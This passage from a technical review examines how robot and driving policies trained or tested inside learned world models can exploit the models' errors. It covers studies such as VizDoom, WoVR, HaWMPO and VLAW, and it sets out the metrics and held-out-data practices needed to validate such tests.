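The example is pessimistic in one respect, because real policies differ in quality. If their real success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of the ten policies scores 10.9 points above the average policy. About half of that lead is real, so the developer gains 5.4 points by choosing it, but its score is still 5.4 points too high. A world model can therefore help a developer choose a better policy even when it overestimates how good that policy is.

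Developers can easily make 100 comparisons, since they save many versions of a policy during training, try different settings and keep the version with the highest score. Saved versions of one policy behave alike, so the world model's errors for them are similar, and picking the best of 100 inflates the score less than it would with 100 unrelated policies. Choosing can also only pick from the errors that happen to occur among the candidates. Training can do much more damage because it keeps changing the policy in whatever way raises its score in the world model, as with the sloppy grasp.

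### Fireballs that never came

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration in *World Models* (2018), using a task from VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network on recordings of random play to predict the game. They then trained a controller entirely inside the network's predictions and tested it in the actual game.

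In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick worked in the game. To make such tricks less reliable, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its predictions more random. These were the average scores:

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the game |
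|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the limit in the world model but did slightly worse in the game than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it did better in the game than in the model. A developer who relied on the world model's scores would have chosen the worst of the five controllers. Scores varied a lot from one game to the next, but the gap between model and game scores at low temperatures is far too large to be due to chance.

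Randomness made the model better for training, but too much of it made the task too hard to learn well. The only way to find the best setting was to play the actual game.

### False successes in robot training

Policies can also exploit video world models for robots. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hallucination" for a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes when a policy interacts with a world model. Its policies control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. The world model, based on a video generator with 5 billion parameters, generates images of the result of each series of movements. The reward depends on whether a small image classifier labels the task as completed in those images.

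Most of the experiments used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. Jiang and colleagues gave the initial policy one demonstration of each task, trained the world model on 1,500 runs of that policy, and then trained the policy further inside the world model. Success inside the world model kept rising while success outside it lagged. The outside test, which they label the real environment, appears to have been LIBERO's own physics simulator.

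They used two remedies. First, they updated the world model partway through with 1,000 new runs of the improved policy, after which the success rates inside and outside the world model agreed more closely. Second, they started some of the imagined runs from a recorded moment just before the point where the initial policy tends to fail. A video world model builds each new clip on its own earlier output, so errors accumulate. Starting close to the difficult moment gives them less time to build up.

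To separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data, Jiang and colleagues compared several versions on two of LIBERO's four groups of tasks:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 runs of the initial policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 runs of the initial policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 initial runs and 1,000 runs of the improved policy | 82.5% |
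| The same 2,500 runs, but every imagined run starts at the beginning | 79.7% |

Another 1,000 runs of the old policy added less than two points, while 1,000 runs of the improved policy added almost seven. This is consistent with the policy having moved into situations the world model had not learned. It also means a world model needs new data from outside the model whenever training changes the policy substantially.

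Across all four groups of tasks, success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method, WMPO, which treats the world model as an ordinary simulator, reached 50.9% and did not improve success on the group with the longest tasks. Jiang and colleagues also tested their policies on two physical robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task. Success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the other, whose control is less precise. WMPO reached 64.5% and 18.9% on the same two arms, respectively.

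Another team, at the Chinese retailer JD, tried to reduce the reward for false successes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate model to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame clip is. They produced its training labels by replaying recorded actions in the world model and comparing the generated clips with the recorded ones on visual features, depth, motion and image quality. During policy training, the reward becomes:

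$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

$R$ is the original reward, $H$ is the estimated unreliability from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a clip with an unreliability of 0.8, a reward of 1 falls to 0.76 if $\alpha$ is 0.3, and to 0.2 if $\alpha$ is 1.

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%. WoVR reached 60.9% in the same comparison, but without its update of the world model, so the result doesn't show which full method is better. HaWMPO also tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each group of tasks based on the results, which may have raised its score slightly through the selection effect described above. The paper gives two figures for one group, 61.6% in the main comparison and 66.2% in the analysis of the penalty. On a physical robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 of 40 before training,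 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The penalty works only where the reliability model detects the error. If that model rates a jumping cup as reliable, the policy receives nearly the full reward. Further training could even favour the false successes that the reliability model misses, because those still bring a high reward.

### A method that worked once and then failed

Two studies of the same method, VLAW, reached opposite results. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved a policy and its world model in turn, over two rounds, on a physical robot arm.

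1. The robot attempted each kind of task 50 times.
2. The team trained the world model on these attempts, including the failures.
3. The policy made 500 attempts at each kind of task inside the world model.
4. A vision-language model picked out the attempts that appeared to succeed.
5. The policy learned to imitate these, along with its real successes.

The tasks included stacking blocks, opening a book and scooping peanuts into a bowl. The success rate on the physical robot rose by 39.2 percentage points over the initial policy. Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 of those points to the imagined attempts, based on a comparison with a policy that learned only from its real successes.

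The real failures mattered because demonstrations mostly show success. Guo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded real-world interactions, 30 successful and 20 failed, in two versions of the world model. One version had been trained further on expert demonstrations alone, and the other on the robot's own attempts as well.

| World model's training | Real failures shown as successes | Real successes shown as failures | Success rate in the world model |
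|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 | 78% |
| Demonstrations and the robot's own attempts | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 | 54% |

The real success rate was 60%. The model trained mostly on successes overstated it by 18 points, while the other understated it by six. The false successes matter more for training than these average errors indicate. Of the first model's 39 apparent successes, 11 were actions that fail in reality, and a policy that imitates apparent successes would learn from them as good examples.

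Chen and colleagues at Peking University tried to reproduce VLAW in the RoboTwin simulator, on a task where the robot has to rotate a QR code. They started from the same world model, Ctrl-World, but used a different policy. Although they updated the world model in each round, success fell from 59% to 46% after the first round and to 14% after the second, with 100 test episodes at each stage.

The imagined attempts had two kinds of fault. Some showed apparent progress only because an arm was distorted or a gripper had disappeared. Others looked convincing but did not follow the policy's commands. In an example from another task, the world model showed the robot lifting a cup and pouring out its contents, but the cup stayed where it was when the simulator ran the same commands.

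To remove such attempts, Chen and colleagues added a second filter. The first keeps an attempt if a vision-language model detects enough progress on the task. The second compares the arm's motion in the video with the motion the commands should produce. They tested the revised procedure on a bin-emptying task. Of 3,000 imagined attempts in the first round, 962 passed the progress filter, but over half of those failed the motion check, leaving 452. After two rounds, success had risen from 52% to 57%.

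Training in a world model that had learned from a wider range of actions raised success on the same task from 52% to 65%. This model also led to better results than the original on all four tasks tested on physical robots. In one, putting pens into a holder, training in the original world model reduced success from 72% to 64%, while training in the new one raised it to 88%. Each of the pen figures comes from only 25 trials, so the decline may be due to chance, but the fall from 59% to 14% in the simulator is too large to explain that way.

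The failed reproduction shows that the method can make a policy much worse while its imagined attempts inside the world model still look successful. It doesn't refute the original result, since the policy, the tasks and the test environment all differed.

### Accurate predictions and robots that fall

One safeguard would be to require accurate predictions from a world model before training a policy in it. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested whether accuracy is enough, using the Robotic World Model, a published neural network that predicts the movement of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model has no camera input. Fifty times a second, it predicts 45 numbers, such as the body's speed and the angle of each joint. Policies learn to walk in runs of 100 time steps, or two seconds, generated by the model.

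Singh trained policies inside 33 simulators, including the released network, altered copies of it and networks trained from scratch. Singh then tested the policies in a separate physics model of the robot, built by hand in the simulator MuJoCo. Singh had trained 18 copies of the released network further on data from this physics model. All 18 predicted more accurately than the released network, both one step and eight steps ahead. But policies trained in 13 of them failed the test, while policies trained in the released network walked. As few as 20 further training steps were enough to cause this failure. Policies trained in the networks built from scratch all fell or stood still, even though one of those networks predicted the test physics more accurately one step ahead than the released network did.

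Short-term accuracy may not be enough, because a policy depends on much longer predictions. Networks trained only to predict the next step were more accurate than the published design one step ahead, but after two seconds their error was 2.6 times as large. The way the system detects falls may also matter. A separate network predicts falls and is trained only on recorded states, never on the simulator's predictions. During an imagined run, the robot is counted as fallen only if this network predicts a fall. The ten released recordings contain no falls, so a simulator trained on them alone has no example of one.

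A follow-up version of the system has a safeguard similar to HaWMPO's penalty. It uses five predictors and reduces the reward when they disagree. Singh found that disagreement was good for identifying the worse predictions but not for estimating the size of their errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from a well-calibrated estimate. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore tend to apply to the less accurate predictions, but developers would have to set its strength some other way.

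The audit has a single author and is limited to one robot with one gait on flat ground. The recordings came from a simulator, the test physics was Singh's own model, and no policy ran on a physical robot. A policy that stands still may have failed to learn, rather than learned to exploit an error. Singh also tested whether any accuracy check could rank simulators by the policies they produce, using criteria set in advance, but the results from 9 and then 19 simulators were inconclusive. Accuracy could therefore still be somewhat informative, but in this system it was not enough to show that a policy would walk.

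In a secondary test, Singh ran the original developers' walking policy, which was known to work, inside each simulator, and the results ranked the simulators well. This test can identify a simulator that counts good walking as failure, but a simulator could pass it and still reward a bad gait that the known policy never uses.

### Driving policies trained in reconstructions and world models

Developers of driving systems have published fewer tests outside the training environment. *RAD* (2025) trained an end-to-end driving policy by trial and error in reconstructions of recorded streets. The reconstructions used Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. In tests on other streets reconstructed in the same way, the policy collided about a third as often as policies that had only imitated human drivers.

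Using different streets for testing guards against memorisation, but the training and test images still share the reconstruction method's faults, such as smeared surfaces when the car leaves the recorded path. The policies trained by imitation had not practised in such images, so part of *RAD*'s advantage may come from familiarity with them. The other vehicles in these reconstructions also repeat their recorded movements. A policy can learn to cut in front of a car that never brakes or speeds up in response, and the test would not reveal whether it relies on that.

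*REAP* (2026), which trained a parking policy in the same kind of reconstruction, also reports parking a real car. A real car has physical cameras, tyres and steering delays, so this test can reveal errors that another reconstruction would repeat. It is stronger evidence than *RAD*'s test for the task it covers. But parking is slow and involves little traffic, so success at it is weak evidence of how a policy trained in reconstructions would merge on a motorway.

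*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) presents a single world model for both training and evaluating driving systems. The model generates video for up to seven cameras and responds to planned movements. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car manufacturer, trained it on real driving and robot recordings, crashes from CARLA and other simulation software, and videos of rare hazards from an open-source video generator. The team based the generator's prompts on 10,000 driving clips and removed poor results by hand. Any errors they missed could pass from the generator into the world model, and from there into both the training and the testing of a policy.

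However, the team tested the policy trained in the world model on 1,000 scenes from NAVSIM, an outside benchmark built from real driving recordings. A policy receives real sensor data and plans a path for the next few seconds, and software scores the path for collisions, progress and comfort. A policy that had learned to depend on the look of generated video would probably do badly on this test.

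NAVSIM is less suited to revealing whether a policy has exploited the way a world model reacts, because the policy plans once and does not see the results of its actions. If it had wrongly learned that cars behind it always brake in time, a test of a few seconds with recorded traffic might not expose the mistake. The data are also not fully separate, since NAVSIM takes its scenes from the nuPlan recordings and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* lists nuPlan among the world model's training data. A good NAVSIM result would support the view that the policy learned something useful, but it would not establish that scores inside the world model match those of real vehicles. Establishing that would require testing the same policy in both the world model and real vehicles.

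### What real improvements show

Several of these policies improved in independent tests. The arms in the WoVR experiments succeeded more often on physical tasks, as did the robot in the original VLAW study. Ha and Schmidhuber's best controller did well in the actual game, and comma.ai has field-tested a driving policy that it trained in a world model. Supporters of world-model training can argue that these policies should have got worse if exploiting the model's errors were unavoidable.

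Real-world improvement after training in a world model is good evidence that the model is useful for training, but it does not show that the model's test scores are accurate. Suppose that training raises a policy's real success rate from 50% to 70% and its success rate in the world model from 55% to 95%. The training worked, but the world model's overestimate grew from 5 to 25 percentage points. A report that gives only the real improvement would omit this larger error.

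The successful robot studies also brought in new data during training. Guo and colleagues collected new real attempts in each round, and Jiang and colleagues updated their world model with runs of the improved policy. Their results support world-model training with regular corrections from outside. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a developer trains, selects and tests a policy in one unchanging model.

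Published successes are probably not a fair sample, because researchers have little reason to write a paper about a method that made their robot worse. The failed reproduction of VLAW, for example, appears in the appendix of a paper mainly about a new benchmark and a new world model. We therefore don't know how often training in a world model harms a policy.

A world model that accurately scores policies trained outside it may still overrate a policy trained inside it, because only the latter has had the opportunity to adapt to the model's errors. Engineers can check for this by comparing the policy's success inside and outside the world model at several points during training. If the two rise together, the policy is probably learning the task. If success outside rises but lags further behind, as in the WoVR experiments before the update, the policy is improving while its score becomes less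 accurate. If success outside stalls or falls while success inside keeps rising, further training is likely to inflate the score more than it improves the policy.

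## How well world-model tests predict real results

A developer can rely on a world-model test only if its scores agree with results outside the world model. Several teams have checked this by running the same robot policies inside and outside a world model. They hope to replace some physical trials, which take a lot of labour. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of one policy, OpenVLA.

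The policies in these comparisons learned from demonstrations or other outside data, so the agreement may not hold for policies optimised inside the world model. All the studies below used robot arms, which are cheaper and safer to test in the real world than cars.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a study tests $n$ policies. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $P_i$ the success rate in the world model. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of success rates follow a straight line:

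$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(P_i - \bar{P})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2 \,\sum_i (P_i - \bar{P})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ and $\bar{P}$ are the averages. The result is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes into account how much a wrong ranking matters. When the world model puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The MMRV takes the largest violation for each policy and averages these:

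$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{wrong order}]$$

The last factor is 1 if the world model puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect ranking has an MMRV of 0.

Finally, the mean absolute gap is the average size of the error in the success rates:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |P_i - R_i|$$

Inflation keeps the sign of each error, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out when averaged. In the absolute gap they can't.

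The four measures can disagree. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and three world models predict the following:

| World model | Predicted success (%) | Pearson | Rank | MMRV | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 20 points |
| B | 44, 48, 52, 56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 16 points |
| C | 25, 50, 45, 80 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 7.5 points |

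World model A's scores correlate perfectly with real results, although every score is 20 points too high. World model B's scores also correlate perfectly, but they make the best policy look only slightly better than the worst. World model C gives the most accurate success rates but ranks the two middle policies in the wrong order. A developer who only wants to choose a policy would do better with A, while one who has to report how often a robot fails would do better with C.

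A constant error like A's is easy to correct once some real trials have revealed it, provided it stays the same for the next policy. MMRV also has a weakness, which is that it can't exceed the spread of the real success rates. If all the policies succeed between 50% and 52% of the time, MMRV is at most 0.02, even if the world model reverses the whole ranking.

### Comparisons with real robots

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares eight versions of one policy for a two-armed robot. The team built the world model by fine-tuning the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. Given a starting image and a series of arm positions, it generates what the robot's four cameras would see next. The policies attempted five tasks in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language.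 Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including tests in altered scenes.

The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones, but they were too low. A developer who relied on them might have rejected a policy that was good enough, but would not have overstated the robot's reliability.

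The team also used an image editor to alter the starting scenes, adding a coloured cloth as a background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with physical objects and tested five versions of the policy in them. For the best version, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least and the unfamiliar objects most. The correlation across the types of change was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, though the predicted rates were again too low. With unfamiliar objects, all five versions succeeded so rarely that the team found them hard to rank. One possible reason appeared in the generated videos, where a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl went for a more familiar banana instead.

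Rebuilding the scenes makes this a demanding test, and using human judges avoids the errors an automatic judge would make. But eight versions of one policy probably behave more alike than eight unrelated policies would. The real success rates are also uncertain. If each version had one real trial per combination of scene and instruction, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

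*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared four policies of different designs: Diffusion Policy, OpenVLA, DexVLA and π0. The stated aim was to rank policies correctly rather than to reproduce exact success rates. The researchers fine-tuned the video generator Wan 2.1 on 1,400 real recordings of a two-armed robot, and a vision-language model judged the generated videos. Each of the five tasks had 40 runs, and the researchers carried out over 1,000 real trials in total.

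For three of the tasks, they also ran the policies in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator with a matching robot, after making its images look more realistic:

| Task | Pearson, WorldEval | MMRV, WorldEval | Pearson, RoboTwin | MMRV, RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup | 0.958 | 0.000 | 0.328 | 0.332 |
| Strike a block | 0.887 | 0.133 | 0.442 | 0.266 |
| Hand over a block | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.465 | 0.187 |

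WorldEval's results matched the real robot's much more closely than the conventional simulator's did. When the team moved the same three tasks to an office, a living room and a kitchen that the policies had not seen in training, the correlation was still 0.927 and the MMRV 0.047. But the result depends heavily on how the robot's actions are encoded for the world model. With one alternative encoding, the correlation was −0.862, so policies that did better in reality tended to score worse in the world model.

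Ma and colleagues rated individual rollouts using WMBench, a benchmark of 2,989 real trajectories from eight tasks. About half the trajectories came from human operators and half from versions of a policy called GigaBrain. In each test, a world model starts from the first frame of a real episode, the policy acts in it, and annotators compare the outcome with what the real robot did. The study drew on 324,000 generated segments from a competition with over 100 teams. At about 20 to 30 segments per complete episode, that is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes.

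The annotators scored each episode from 0 to 3. A correct outcome earned 3 if the video was good and 2 if it was flawed, while a wrong outcome earned 1 if the video was good and 0 if it was bad. The average may therefore not show how often a world model gets the outcome right, which matters most for testing. A model that gets every outcome right in flawed videos averages 2, and so does one that gets half of the outcomes wrong in good videos.

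The study also shows that automatic measures of video quality can mislead. Across the submissions, background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the annotators' scores. A world model that ignores the robot's actions and generates a motionless video has a very stable background but is useless as a test. Ma and colleagues also found that models which generate good short clips can deteriorate badly over 40 seconds, with drifting viewpoints and objects that lose their identity. Short clips are therefore poor evidence of how well a model can test longer tasks.

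### Comparisons with another simulator

Some studies compare the world model with a conventional simulator, which can run many trials cheaply from identical starting conditions. Good agreement then shows that the world model imitates the simulator, but the simulator may itself be inaccurate. In the WorldEval study, for example, results from the RoboTwin simulator had low correlations with results from the real robot.

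Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used the LIBERO simulator as their reference. They ran OpenVLA 32 times on each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge. To obtain worse policies, they then added increasing amounts of random noise to OpenVLA's actions. The success rates were as follows:

| Policy and tasks | LIBERO | World model | Difference |
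|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% | −22 points |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% | −16 points |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% | −28 points |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% | −31 points |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% | +41 points |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% | +22 points |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% | +12 points |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the world model ranked the four groups of tasks correctly, as well as the three noisy policies. But combining the two sets of results shows that it wrongly ranked the least noisy of those three policies above the original policy. Averaged over the four groups, the original policy succeeded in about 67% of runs in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The least noisy policy succeeded in 9% and 50%.

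The standard error of the 50% figure is 15 points, so the order of those two scores could be due to chance. Even so, a difference of about 57 points in LIBERO disappeared in the world model. When GPT-4o judged videos with known outcomes, it rarely mistook failures for successes, which suggests that most of the false successes came from the generated video rather than the judge.

No single correction would fix these scores. Adding 24 points would bring the original policy's average close to its true value, but would further inflate the noisy policies' scores.

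*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used RoboTwin as the reference. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks, each ten times with ordinary surfaces and ten times with randomly altered ones, giving 240 episodes. The team then gave each world model the starting images and all the actions from each episode. People judged the generated videos without knowing which model had produced them. The comparison included Ctrl-World, the world model from the VLAW experiments.

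| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Average inflation | 5.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Mean absolute gap | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Pearson correlation | 0.860 | 0.964 |
| Rank correlation | 0.850 | 0.937 |

DreamTrue was better on every measure, but its average inflation of almost zero makes it look more accurate than it was. It got 23 of the 240 outcomes wrong, but the 12 false successes nearly cancelled the 11 false failures in the average. The mean absolute gap also misses some errors, because opposite errors can cancel within a group of ten episodes. Developers concerned about safety should look at false successes separately. DreamTrue showed about 8% of the real failures as successes, and Ctrl-World showed 18%.

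This was an easier task than a closed-loop test because the policies had already chosen their actions based on RoboTwin's images and never had to react to a generated one. The results show how well DreamTrue predicts the consequences of given actions, but the agreement could be lower if the policies chose their actions based on DreamTrue's images.

### World models that learned from the tested policy

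Comparing a world model's predictions with real results is partly circular if the world model was trained on data from the policy being tested, even when the policy was not trained on the world model's output. That data includes how the policy moves and what usually follows, so the world model may predict this policy's results better than those of a policy it was not trained on.

Quevedo and colleagues trained their world model on a large collection of robot data and on LIBERO recordings, which included rollouts of OpenVLA. They then used it to score OpenVLA and noisy versions of it. The noisy versions took actions much less like those in the training data, and their scores were too high instead of too low. If a developer tests a replacement policy in a world model trained on data from the current one, the same pattern could make a worse policy look like an improvement, because the model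 would score the old policy too low and the new one too high. The error would probably be smaller than in the noise experiment, since a competent new policy is likely to move more like the old one than a noisy version does.

WorldEval links its world model more closely to the policy being tested. The world model receives "latent actions", the numbers inside the policy's network just before it produces a movement, instead of the arm's commanded movements. These numbers have no fixed meaning, so the world model has to learn what each pattern represents. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on latent actions from the final policy checkpoint, the last saved version.

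They also scored earlier versions of the policies on clearing a table. For π0, the average predicted success on three objects rose from 37% after 5,000 training steps to 46% after 30,000 and 76% after 60,000. They interpret this as real improvement, and much of it may be. But they also report that the latent actions of undertrained policies differ from those of the final version, which reduces the quality of the generated video. An earlier version can therefore score lower partly because its actions are unfamiliar to the world model, and not only because it is worse at the task.

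Earlier versions usually perform worse in reality, so this penalty pushes their scores in the right direction. That can make the world model's agreement with real results look better than it would be for unfamiliar policies. The world model might also give a low score to a new policy that performs better but represents its movements differently.

The same concern applies to the claim that WorldEval can detect dangerous policies. In one real trial, a version of DexVLA raised both of the robot's arms straight up. Given that policy's latent actions, the world model produced a video that broke up into a mosaic. WorldEval treats this as a warning sign, but a mosaic shows only that the model could not interpret the latent actions. The test could therefore flag a safe policy whose latent actions are unfamiliar, or miss a dangerous one whose latent actions are familiar.

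Unfamiliar actions led to scores that were too high in the noise experiment, but they probably lead to scores that are too low in WorldEval. A developer therefore can't assume that a world model's scores for unfamiliar policies will be wrong in a particular direction.

Keeping the test episodes out of the training data does not fully solve the problem. WMBench separates its training and test data by episode, which prevents a world model from memorising a test run. But if the training data includes other episodes from the same version of GigaBrain, the world model may still have learned how that policy moves. In the DreamTrue study by Li and colleagues, the world model's training data included recordings from RoboTwin, the reference for its scores, and the four policies had also trained on RoboTwin tasks. Although the test episodes were new, agreement between the model's scores and the RoboTwin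 results is little evidence of how the model would score those policies on a physical robot.

Developers sometimes deliberately train the world model on the behaviour of the policy being tested. In WoVR+, which extends WoVR to robots with several cameras, Jiang and colleagues again train the world model on runs of the initial policy. This is sensible if the aim is to improve that policy, but success with that policy is weak evidence about others.

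They also measured how accuracy changes with less familiar actions. On held-out demonstrations in RoboTwin, the predicted main camera image had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels (higher means closer to the correct image). When they added the kind of random variation that policies use to explore during training, the ratio was 18.6 decibels, which means more than twice the squared error per pixel. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sequences.

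A world model that is accurate on familiar actions can still make much more serious errors on unfamiliar ones. Before its last stage of training, DreamTrue reproduced held-out recordings more closely than four rival world models did. Its developers then changed the endpoints of recorded arm movements so that the gripper might miss the object. Annotators found physically implausible interactions, such as an object rising after a missed grasp, in 48% of the resulting videos. Further training aimed at such faults reduced the figure to 6%, but measured accuracy on recorded actions hardly changed, so a validation study that used only recorded actions would have missed almost all of the improvement.

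### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose a study tests two policies on three tasks and reports a correlation of 0.97 over the six pairs of success rates. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval begins with Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The Fisher transform of $r = 0.97$ is $z = 2.09$. With six pairs, the 95% margin is $1.96/\sqrt{3} = 1.13$, so $z$ lies between 0.96 and 3.22. Converting back gives an interval for the correlation of about 0.74 to 0.997. This interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes six independent pairs, while these come from only two policies and three tasks.

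There is also a more basic problem. The following success rates, in per cent, have a correlation of 0.97:

| Task | Policy A, real | Policy B, real | Policy A, world model | Policy B, world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94 | 86 | 86 | 94 |
| Medium | 54 | 46 | 46 | 54 |
| Hard | 14 | 6 | 6 | 14 |

Policy A is better on every task, but the world model scores policy B higher on every task. The correlation is still high because the world model gives higher scores on the easy task than on the hard one, a difference the developer probably already knew about. The rank correlation is also high, at 0.83. The mistake is visible only when the policies are compared within each task.

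DreamTrue's correlation of 0.964 combines 24 groups of episodes from different tasks, policies and visual settings, so differences in difficulty may account for part of it. DreamTrue also predicted 90% of individual outcomes correctly, which is stronger evidence because a world model could not usually identify which attempts fail from task difficulty alone.

The WorldEval study avoids this problem by calculating a separate correlation for each task, but each is based on only four policies. The highest correlation, 0.980, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to almost 1, and the interval for the lowest, 0.887, includes zero. Similar results on three tasks are more convincing than a result on one, although all three tasks used the same four policies.

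Large differences between policies can also produce a high correlation. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 0%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and the world model predicts 0%, 80%, 75% and 70%. The predictions correctly rank the policy that never works last, but reverse the order of the other three. The correlation is still 0.98, and the MMRV is only 0.06. Developers mainly need help choosing between good policies rather than identifying one that never works, and here the world model would lead them to choose the worst of the three good ones.

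### What a validation study needs

A convincing study would test many policies on each task and report how they rank within that task. With 13 independent policies, a correlation of 0.97 would have a 95% confidence interval starting at about 0.90, compared with 0.74 for six policies. Policies with different designs and training data are more informative than saved versions of one policy.

The study should also include policies that fail in different ways. Some should narrowly miss their grasp, drop the object halfway or pick up the wrong thing, because a world model may wrongly show these failures as successes. Policies with random noise are easy to add, but their jerky movements may not resemble a trained policy's failures. Because the weakest policies could produce most of the correlation, the researchers should also report the ranking among the best policies alone.

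Some of the policies must be new to the world model, so researchers should leave all rollouts and latent actions from these policies and their earlier versions out of its training data. Comparing the errors for familiar and unfamiliar policies would show how much of the agreement with real results depends on familiarity. If the world model underestimates the scores of familiar policies by 20 points and overestimates those of unfamiliar ones by 20, its errors can average zero, but it is unfit for comparing an old policy with its replacement.

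The reference results also need enough trials. If two policies have true success rates of 60% and 50%, and each gets 40 real trials, the worse one will score higher about 15% of the time. A world model that had ranked them correctly would then appear to be wrong.

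## Real test data: what must be held back, and how much is needed

Every method for finding an error shared by the generator and the tested system depends at some point on real data. That data is useful only if neither of them has learned from it and there is enough of it to reveal the failures that matter.

### What "held out" has to mean

In ordinary machine learning, a test set counts as held out if the tested model did not train on it. This condition is too weak when a generator supplies training data, because details of the test recordings can reach the system through the generator. Real data are held out only if developers used them in none of these steps:

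- pretraining the generator or any model it builds on
- fine-tuning the generator for driving or robotics
- filtering its output, or training the detector or judge that does the filtering
- choosing between saved versions of the generator or the tested system
- building the scenes for the generated test

If a generator has learned a junction from the test recordings, it can reproduce that junction in the training data, and the system is then tested on a place it has already seen. Using the test data to choose between versions of the generator does less obvious harm. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions of a world model with the same 40 real trials and keeps the version whose scores agree best. Part of that agreement is luck, just as the top score among ten equally good policies is partly luck, so the developer needs new trials to measure the chosen version's accuracy.

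Real failures also stop being test data once engineers rebuild them as simulated scenes to train the next version. The system will probably improve, but a good result on those scenes no longer shows how it handles new ones.

### Splitting by place, time and vehicle

Setting aside every tenth frame of a recording does not produce held-out data, because the frames on either side are almost identical. Setting aside whole drives is better but may still not be enough. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines this problem for online mapping, in which a car works out the lane lines and road edges around it from its own sensors. The widely used nuScenes dataset puts each drive entirely in the training, validation or test set, but its cars drove down the same streets many times, so 79% of the validation samples and 86% of the test samples lie within five metres of a training sample.

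The researchers split the data by area instead and retrained the published methods. The mean average precision of MapTRv2, one of the best camera-based methods, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was about 21 when the training and test data came from different cities. Under the original split, a related method had drawn road edges that were hidden from its cameras, which suggests that it had memorised the streets.

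The original split also exaggerated the value of extra data. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points under the original split, but by at most 0.7 under the split by area. The methods ranked in largely the same order under both splits, so the old scores were still of some use for comparing them. *MapLightning* (2026) now uses the split by area as its default, while *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) also reports results on the original split for comparison with earlier work.

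These scores were inflated even though no generator was involved. A generator that has learned the same streets gives the system a second way to learn them, even if the developer removes the original recordings from the system's training data.

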